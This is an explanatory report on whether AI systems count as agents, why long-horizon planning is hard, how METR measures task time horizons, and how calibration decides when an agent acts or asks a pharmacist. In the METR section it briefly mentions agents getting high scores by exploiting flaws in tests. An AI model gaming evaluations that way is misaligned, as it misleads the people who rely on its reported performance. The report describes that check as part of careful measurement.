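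The change has to last, and the system needs a way to detect it. A mouse that slips once can do nothing about it. If the ice changes permanently and the mouse plays many rounds, it can learn, and the experimenter compares its behaviour after it has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues then test what the adaptation is for by breaking the link between the action and its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer influenced where it ended up, moving the cheese should not change that choice.

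The same procedure works for the pharmacy:

1. Choose the variables: packs ordered, packs delivered and whether the drug runs out.
2. Record how the system orders while the supplier delivers in full.
3. Change the supplier permanently, so that it delivers half of every order.
4. Let the system receive its usual information for long enough to learn from it.
5. Record how it orders now, and compare.
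6. Repeat the comparison with a central warehouse that keeps the shelf full whatever the pharmacy orders. If the system had adapted in order to prevent shortages, it should no longer adapt.

Suppose a script reorders stock when it falls to 40 packs, with a target of 70. It orders 30 packs but receives only 15, so stock soon falls to 40 again and it places another order. The script now orders more often, but its rule hasn't changed, so it fails at step 5. The project lead would probably have set higher levels had they known about the short deliveries, but then the designer would have done the adapting, not the script. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat is not an agent on its own, but is one when considered together with the process that created it.

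When a small network is trained in a simulated pharmacy, the adaptation happens during training. If the simulated supplier delivers half of each order, training will tend to produce a network that orders twice as much. Once developers have frozen the network and installed it, it won't adapt to a change that wasn't in its training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

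The ordering agent is harder to classify. When it receives 15 packs instead of 30, it looks for the other 15 elsewhere. This could just be a response to a new stock count, like the script's extra orders. There would be better evidence that it had changed its rule if, after several short deliveries, it began asking that supplier for 60 packs whenever it needed 30, or stopped using the supplier. Its weights would be the same, but the delivery records in its prompt would have caused the change.

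To judge whether a system adapts, it makes more sense to look at the rule it follows given what it has learned so far than at its complete mapping from inputs to actions. If the ordering agent didn't adapt because its complete mapping from records to orders never changed, people might not adapt either, since one could describe a person's brain at birth as a fixed mapping from everything the person later experiences to everything they do. Kenton and colleagues intend their test to count humans as agents. Judged by the rule it currently follows, the ordering agent adapts at run time for as long as the short deliveries stay in its context. The learning agent also adapts at run time, and it keeps the change into next month because it stores the lesson.

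Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on this test in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* and name the two kinds of adaptation. A language model adapts "contextually", by using the conversation so far, while an advanced robotic gripper adapts "parametrically", by updating its policy after successes and failures. They attribute contextual adaptation even to a plain language model, so adaptation alone doesn't separate an agent from a chatbot, and we still have to check whether the system changes anything outside the conversation.

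Language-model agents are unusually easy to test. Kenton and colleagues note that one can inform a human of a change by telling them about it. Testers could likewise add a sentence to the ordering agent's prompt saying that the supplier now delivers half of every order, and see how the agent responds. They couldn't test the reorder script this way because it has no input for such a sentence.

A slightly better script could pass, however. Suppose it keeps a running average of the fraction delivered and divides each order by it. Once the average reaches one half, it orders 60 packs to get 30. One line of arithmetic has let it adapt to a change in what its orders achieve. Foster would still call it a simple program, because the structure of its rule is fixed. It would also fail if the supplier instead delivered in full but three days late. So a single pass shows little about a system's agency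 unless the tester reports which changes they tried. The range of changes a system can adapt to is probably more informative than any one result.

### Does the answer depend on where the boundary is?

The script counts as an agent only if we consider it together with its designer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system is an agent depends on choices like this one. In the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and uses that goal to guide its actions. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these four criteria, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

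The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on what the agent is doing. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a person's stick may be part of either. On the source of action, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who state that their method is relative to the variables in the model. Any behaviour fits some goal, so even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. More formally, if the reward is zero for every outcome, every behaviour is optimal, so behaviour alone can't show what a system is trying to achieve. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. The script orders 30 packs at a stock of 40 and 35 at a stock of 35, which an observer can call either adaptation or one fixed rule.

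Kenton and colleagues found that the choice of variables affects how many agents there are. Their example is a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton later wrote in an online discussion that he expected some agency to remain in the coarser model, but that he had no results on this.

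Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The weak point is their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Both statements are true, and which matters depends on what one wants to know. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Kenton and colleagues also advise choosing variables that represent things the modeller cares about and are clear to measure and change.

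For a deployed system, the purpose of the assessment often determines where to draw the system's boundary. A hospital that wants to know what will happen if deliveries fall by half over a bank holiday should include only what will be running then. That includes the script but not the project lead, so the script fails the test, while the ordering agent may pass. An investigator who wants to know why the hospital ran out of morphine should include the lead. Comparisons between systems also depend less on the choice of boundary than judgments of a single system do. If the observer leaves the designers out of both systems, only the ordering agent adapts, whereas both adapt if the designers are included. It is hard to find a boundary that makes the script more agentic than the ordering agent when applied equally to both.

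Another reply is to look for a property that a system has regardless of who is observing it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes one based on how a system transforms information internally. To be an agent, a system must transform its inputs so that they can't be recovered from the result, and how it transforms them must be able to change over time. A running average of prices meets the first condition, because many different price histories give the same average, but it fails the second, because the averaging rule stays the same. This test would remove the need to guess at a system's goals. However, someone would still have to decide where the system ends before measuring what happens inside it. The condition is also only necessary, so a system could meet it without being an agent.

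The objection therefore seems right but less damaging than it first appears. A claim that a system is agentic is incomplete unless it specifies what the system includes and what period the claim covers.

### Four profiles from 2025

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't look for a boundary. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. They adapted this scale from the levels of automation for self-driving cars.
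- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The same limited powers earn 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must carry out the effects and 3 in the physical world.
- Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals that the system must split into many competing parts, and finally to goals it generates itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks the system can do.

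Their ratings date from 2025 and cover systems that were already old or ageing then, so they don't describe the systems of late 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are on either side of the boundary between chatbot and agent. Claude 3.5 with tools scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the difference to Claude's ability to carry out long sequences of actions, its access to other software and its stronger reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the underlying models differ too.

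AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on the other three dimensions, so which is more agentic depends on how one weighs autonomy against the rest. Waymo's car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy because it drives on real roads without a human driver and may be unable to undo its actions, but it scores only 2 on generality because it can only drive.

These ratings are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that consistent measurement needs more work. They also stress that a profile describes a particular deployment and can change when developers add tools, memory or better reasoning.

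Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale doesn't fit the ordering agent well. The scale has three kinds of environment: simulated, mediated by people, and physical. The agent can send a real order to a supplier's computer without anyone's approval, but it doesn't physically handle the packs. Many decision systems handle real money through other software in this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 mainly in the mediated category, while noting that its calls to other programs affect the world more directly. The mediated category would probably understate what an agent can do if it can spend $50,000 without approval.

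## Why is reasoning over a long horizon hard, and how far can present systems go?

People call a task "long" for three different reasons. It may take many steps, as when an ordering agent checks 1,000 invoices. Its consequences may arrive late, as when a pharmacy signs a supply contract in a single step but is bound by the terms for two years. Or the system may simply run for a long time, as a thermostat does.

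The strict criterion concerns late consequences. A system's decision horizon is how far ahead it must consider the consequences of its choices. A long running time doesn't by itself lengthen this horizon, and neither do many steps if they are independent. When a system processes a batch of invoices, for example, a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. The hardest tasks combine many steps with late consequences, because an early choice then limits what the system can do later.

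### How much the future counts

Suppose a hospital's wards will need 40 vials of a drug next week. The pharmacy can order them now at £10 each, or wait and pay £25 each for express delivery. A program that minimises this week's spending orders nothing, since £0 is less than £400, and next week it has to spend £1,000. A better demand forecast wouldn't help, because the program's objective doesn't include next week's spending.

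Reinforcement learning usually avoids this by maximising the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward's weight with each step of delay. Costs are negative rewards. If each step is a week, ordering now has a return of −400 and waiting has a return of −1,000γ, so the program orders now whenever γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.3 it waits, even if it has correctly predicted the express bill, because £1,000 next week counts as only £300.

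The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Rewards at or beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its full weight. The horizon in days also depends on how often the system decides. In the earlier example of a discounted year's supply of a drug that expires in eight months, a program rewarded for low prices per pack gets its reward today, while the loss from expired packs arrives about 240 days later. If the program decides daily, that loss has 79% of its full weight at γ = 0.999 and 9% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 the weight is about one part in 100 billion, so the program would accept the offer however many packs went to waste.

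Designers can't always avoid the problem by setting γ to 1, because if the task has no end, the total reward may be infinite for good and bad policies alike. Distant rewards also depend on more chance events, so a program that gives them more weight usually needs more experience to learn. A γ of 0.99 can be read as a 1% chance each day that the task ends, for instance because the hospital stops using the drug. A language-model agent usually receives no γ, so if it is told to prevent shortages while staying within budget, it has to infer how much next spring matters.

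### Why looking ahead is difficult

Even when a system has the right objective, the number of possible plans grows very quickly as the horizon gets longer. If a program chooses among ten order sizes each day, there are 10³⁰ possible plans for 30 days. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all.

Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by starting from the last day and working backwards. It gives each state s a value V, the best return obtainable from there:

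V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The state s′ follows action a. If chance affects what follows, the program averages over the possible next states. The method works because the best order with 40 packs on day 12 doesn't depend on how the stock reached 40. With stock levels from 0 to 100, the program evaluates only 101 × 10 × 30 = 30,300 combinations. But every further detail that matters, such as expiry dates or orders in transit, multiplies the number of states. Ten drugs that share one budget have about 10²⁰ combinations of stock levels. Practical planners therefore look ahead a limited number of days, examine only the more promising plans, or use a rough estimate of the value of what comes later.

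Hidden state makes the growth worse, because a good plan has to depend on what the system finds out along the way. Suppose the program can either order or wait each day, and the supplier then either replies or doesn't. There are 32 fixed five-day plans, but a plan that responds to the supplier needs a choice for every possible history. Each such plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, possible plans. Some useful actions also only produce information. Asking the supplier whether its factory is still open adds no packs to the shelf, so a system that looks only one step ahead would assign it no value.

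Planning also requires a model of what each action leads to, and small errors in the model accumulate. If the program underestimates daily use by one pack, its forecast will be out by one pack tomorrow and by 30 at the end of the month. When the program searches through many plans, the plan that looks best is also often one that the model is wrong about. If the model uses a delivery time of six days when the supplier takes nine, the plans that look cheapest will be those that let stock fall to six days' supply before reordering.

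A common defence, called receding-horizon planning, is to plan a month ahead, carry out only the first day's action, and plan again the next morning from the actual stock count. This stops errors in the stock forecast from accumulating, but it doesn't correct the belief about the slow supplier.

The remaining obstacle is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. When a drug runs out on the 30th, the cause might be a small order on the 3rd, a warning that the system ignored on the 12th, or a surge in demand that nobody could have foreseen. The simplest learning method treats all 30 daily decisions as equally responsible and needs many months of data to average out the errors, but a pharmacy produces only 12 months of data a year. Late outcomes are also awkward to use as training data because the supplier may have changed by the time they arrive.

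Temporal-difference learning uses experience more efficiently by updating the value of a state after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the reward the system received plus the value of the state it reached, minus the value it expected. The number α sets how far the estimate moves. After one shortage, the system lowers the value of having five packs left and no order on the way. The next time it enters that state, it also lowers the value of the previous state, even if a lucky delivery prevents a shortage that month. In this simple version, the lower value spreads back about one step with each repetition, so it may take dozens of repetitions to reach a cause 30 steps earlier. The system also learns which states tend to come before shortages, which may differ from what caused them.

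### How small errors add up, and what repair can do

If a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. A system that is 99% reliable at each step therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing all 100 steps of a task correctly. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are right.

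| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this relationship that short-task tests can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a single-step test, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long.

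The formula holds only if every error ruins the task, but many errors can be repaired. If the system makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error. The chance of success over 100 steps then rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, the same as if the system made one-tenth as many errors and repaired none.

Recovering from an error depends on catching it in time. An order for 500 packs instead of 50 costs little to correct before the supplier ships it, but a lot afterwards. Recovery also depends on a check that doesn't repeat the original mistake. If a model has misread a ward's request, asking the same model to review the order may only confirm the misreading, whereas comparing the order with the ward's average use might expose it.

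Language models can also become more likely to make mistakes once they have made one. To test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, Sinha and colleagues gave them both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The models had to look up the numbers that stood for certain words and keep a running total. They still failed when this simple task became long enough. They were also more likely to make an error when the text in front of them contained their own earlier errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Making the models larger didn't reduce this effect, but letting them generate intermediate reasoning before each answer did.

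Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first mistake. But it makes repair less likely to succeed, because the mistakes already in the prompt make further errors more likely. A harness might reduce the problem by replacing a wrong entry with the corrected one instead of keeping both in the prompt.

A related result is older than today's language models. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), studied programs that learn by copying an expert's decisions. Suppose a program errs with probability ε in the kinds of situation the expert met. If each error cost one unit and had no further effect, the expected cost over T steps would be εT. But an error can take the program into a situation that the expert never got into, where it has no example to copy. In the worst case it then errs at every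 remaining step, so an error at the first step costs T units, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is roughly:

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 1%, this comes to 4.65 units over 30 steps and 18.3 over 60, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the total. Ross and Bagnell proved an upper limit of εT², which grows in the same way. A pharmacy program might learn from a buyer who never let stock fall below 20 packs. If the program orders too little once and the stock falls to five, the buyer's records don't show what to do.

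The following year, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy: let the program act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retrain it on the answers. The total loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further loss. Language models have a version of the original problem, because they first learn to continue text that people wrote and later must continue their own. Reinforcement learning on their own attempts should help, because it trains them in situations that their own choices created.

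### Step-by-step choice and planning

A system can carry out every step correctly and still have chosen the wrong path at the start. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this possibility in an environment without hidden state, chance or errors in the model of the world. The task was to answer questions by following links in a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and from there to the director's birthplace. For each question they supplied a part of the network that was certain to contain a path to the answer. They kept the language model (by default Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model), the agent's design and the scoring signal fixed, and changed only how the system chose its next link:

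- greedy choice takes the link with the best immediate score;
- beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths;
- lookahead tries out where each link leads before choosing.

The accuracy of greedy choice fell rapidly as the number of links needed for an answer grew. Beam search helped only a little, while lookahead lost accuracy more slowly. Wang and colleagues also built traps, which were links with a high immediate score that led to a poor part of the network. Greedy choice and beam search often took the trap at the first decision and rarely recovered. All three methods performed equally well when forced to take a correct first step, and all three failed when forced into the trap. This is good evidence that most of the loss of accuracy came from the early choice and little of it directly from the length of the path.

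Wang and colleagues also proved that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If an immediate score ranks action a above action b, there is always an environment in which a leads to nothing and b leads to as large a return as we like. In the pharmacy, a score based on today's spending ranks waiting first. Raising next week's express price from £25 to £2,500 a vial makes waiting far worse without changing today's score. Beam search has the same weakness however many paths it keeps, because it can drop the best path at the first step if enough other actions score higher but lead to nothing.

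They also prove that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path in some environments where every method based on immediate scores earns nothing. But a system that looks only one step ahead would still fall into a trap that becomes visible only after three steps. The proof therefore shows that some lookahead can be better than none, but not how much a real task needs.

Their method, FLARE, simulates possible continuations, uses the results to choose the next action, and takes only that action before planning again. With FLARE, the small Llama model often outperformed the much stronger GPT-4o when GPT-4o used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

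Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is different from planning, but this depends largely on their definition of reasoning as choosing actions by their immediate score. A model that writes "if we order nothing today, we will have to pay for express delivery next week" before it chooses is looking ahead in ordinary text. Newer models that generate thousands of words of reasoning may do this often. The experiment shows how much greedy choice hurts performance, but not that current models choose greedily. FLARE also requires information about what each action would lead to, which the test environment supplied but a pharmacy would have to estimate.

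### How METR estimates time horizons

The best-known measurements of how far present systems can go come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this isn't how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

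METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one success in an hour and another in four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In a form equivalent to METR's, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

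P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR's long tasks involve many steps that depend on one another. A typical one is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as one long task.

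In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of one hour, according to METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*. Growth has also sped up. The same revision gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but 131 days for models from 2023 onwards alone.

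The figure for any single model is much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes in that revision, mainly because METR changed the set of tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, so the few that remained had a large effect on the estimate. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

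The new tasks raise that ceiling, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that their human times are again mostly estimates. These times could be wrong in the same direction across many tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a horizon of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that inflates all horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate.

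But a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the recent doublings are more impressive than doublings at the same rate would have been in the earlier range.

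### Is the failure rate constant?

A 50% success rate would be far too low for a system that orders medicines, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks when people demand greater reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

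S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the continuous version of pⁿ. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon. For a model whose 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 8.7 hours and the 99% horizon about 23 minutes.

The 80% horizons METR measured are shorter than this model predicts. The figures for GPT-5 come from METR's original report, quoted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates from February 2026.

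| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

METR later found a modelling mistake, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is too little to close the gap (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours if the ratio between the two were the same as for GPT-5, or about two hours if it were the same as for Opus 4.6.

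METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so a low 80% figure means that the curve is flat. The agent fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones. This could happen because an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Ord himself now thinks that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). That paper also cites an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted curves of the form:

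S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With those values, a model that succeeds on 50% of 27-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting between four and eight hours. For humans κ was about 0.37, so their failure rate fell even more steeply.

But the curve would also be flat if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and one hour on the half that suit it badly. Its failure rate is constant within every task. Across all the tasks together, its success rate falls to 80% at about 44 minutes and to 50% at about 4.9 hours, so the 80% horizon is only about a seventh of the 50% horizon. The long tasks it completes are mostly of the kind that suits it,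 which makes its failure rate appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes the general point that results from many different tasks can't by themselves separate the two explanations.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, and they suggest that success depends heavily on the task. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes a second attempt less useful. If every task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, it would rise only to about 58%. A hospital would gain more from finding out which kinds of order its agent gets wrong than from running the agent twice.

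### From test tasks to real work

METR says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times are those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee might need far less. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged their work as a whole.

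The measure is also largely unrelated to the decision horizon. A pharmacist might need half an hour to decide whether to buy the discounted year's supply, which would make it a 30-minute task, although the consequences arrive over eight months. A model that can do debugging work that would take a person 27 hours might still fail to check the expiry date. A short program that compares expected use with the expiry date would get this decision right but fail all of METR's tasks.

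Models are more clearly weak at work without a checkable answer. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for its researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear than where software can check the answer immediately. Faisal does report some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

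Results can look worse on real work even in software, the area METR's tasks cover best. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours for this work, well below 27 hours.

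Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger at higher reliability. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the METR-style horizons he would expect from the models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes and nine minutes respectively. These ratios depend on how index scores are converted to horizons, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison on the same tasks. Some of the tasks employees assigned may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a shortfall more directly. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of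 an employee.

The Remote Labor Index extends the comparison beyond research and software. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, at least as well as the professional who did the work. The best agent at the time succeeded at 2.5% of them. That result is more than a year old and probably a poor guide to present systems, because at the rate METR reports, time horizons would have doubled at least three times since.

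Like METR's tasks, the index is also limited because evaluators judge the work when the agent delivers it. If an agent designed a shop display that looked excellent but fell apart after eight months, the project could still count as a success.

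## What does it mean for a decision system to know what it does not know?

An agent that fails at half of its long tasks is far more useful if people can tell beforehand which half. For that, its confidence in each decision has to match how often such decisions turn out right, and it has to act differently when its confidence is low. A system can "know what it doesn't know" in this sense without being self-aware, and even a few lines of code that count late deliveries could do this.

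### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a system perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

The definition applies to groups of decisions, so if the ordering agent estimates that an order has an 80% chance of preventing a shortage, a single shortage can't show that the estimate was wrong.

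A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and plots the share that were correct in each bin. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may come from only a handful of cases.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin m by its share of the n predictions:

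ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose the agent states 98% confidence for every order and 90% of its orders are right. All its predictions fall in one bin, and its ECE is 0.08. But errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If half the orders in a bin are stated at 82% confidence and always succeed, while the other half are stated at 98% and succeed 80% of the time, the average confidence and the success rate are both 90%, so the bin's error is zero. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the choice of bins can even change which of two methods looks better.

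The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The agent that always says 98% scores:

0.9 × (0.98 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.98 − 0)² ≈ 0.096

Had it said 90%, it would have scored 0.090. More generally, if the true chance of being right is q and the system states p, the expected score is:

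(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the system states, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A system therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence near certainty fairly lightly. The logarithmic score, which averages −ln of the probability given to what happened, penalizes it more heavily. Saying 98% instead of 90% makes the agent's Brier score about 7% worse but its logarithmic score about 26% worse. A system that states 100% and is wrong even once receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

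It also takes many outcomes to check whether an agent's high confidence is justified. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 orders in a row right, so 20 correct orders are weak evidence for a confidence of 98%.

### Telling right decisions from wrong ones

An agent's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without showing which of its decisions are more likely to be wrong. If 90% of its medication orders are right and it reports 90% confidence in every one, the scores are calibrated, but they don't help a pharmacist choose which orders to check.

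This agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give right decisions higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An agent that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that gives every right decision higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

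Suppose another agent also gets 900 of 1,000 orders right. It states 99% confidence for 800 routine orders, of which 792 are right, and 54% for 200 unusual ones, of which 108 are right. It is calibrated, its AUROC is 0.90 and its Brier score is 0.058. The Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so a better score doesn't by itself show better calibration.

AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it uses only the ranking. If the agent stated 99.9% and 98% confidence for the same two groups, its AUROC would still be 0.90, although nearly half of the orders at 98% would be wrong.

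### When to act and when to ask

How much these differences matter depends on what the hospital does with the figures. Let L be the loss from a wrong order and c the cost of asking a pharmacist, who for now always gives the right answer. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while asking costs c. The agent should act alone only if (1 − p)L is less than c, which means:

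p > 1 − c/L

This is a version of the reject option that Chow published in 1970 for programs that classify cases and may decline to answer. With c = £50 and L = £2,000, the threshold is 97.5%, so an agent whose confidence is always 98% acts. If it were right 98% of the time, the expected loss would be £40, but it is right only 90% of the time, so the expected loss is £200. Acting therefore costs the hospital £150 more per order than asking would, although the agent's overconfidence added only 0.0064 to its Brier score.

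Miscalibration causes this kind of loss only when it moves the agent's confidence across the threshold. If asking cost £250, the threshold would be 87.5%, and the agent should act whether its chance of being right was 90% or 98%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to design programs that learn which side of the threshold a case is on without estimating the exact probability.

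The table applies the 97.5% threshold to four agents that each get 900 of 1,000 orders right when they act alone.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% for every order | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.50 | £200 |
| 90% for every order | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | £50 |
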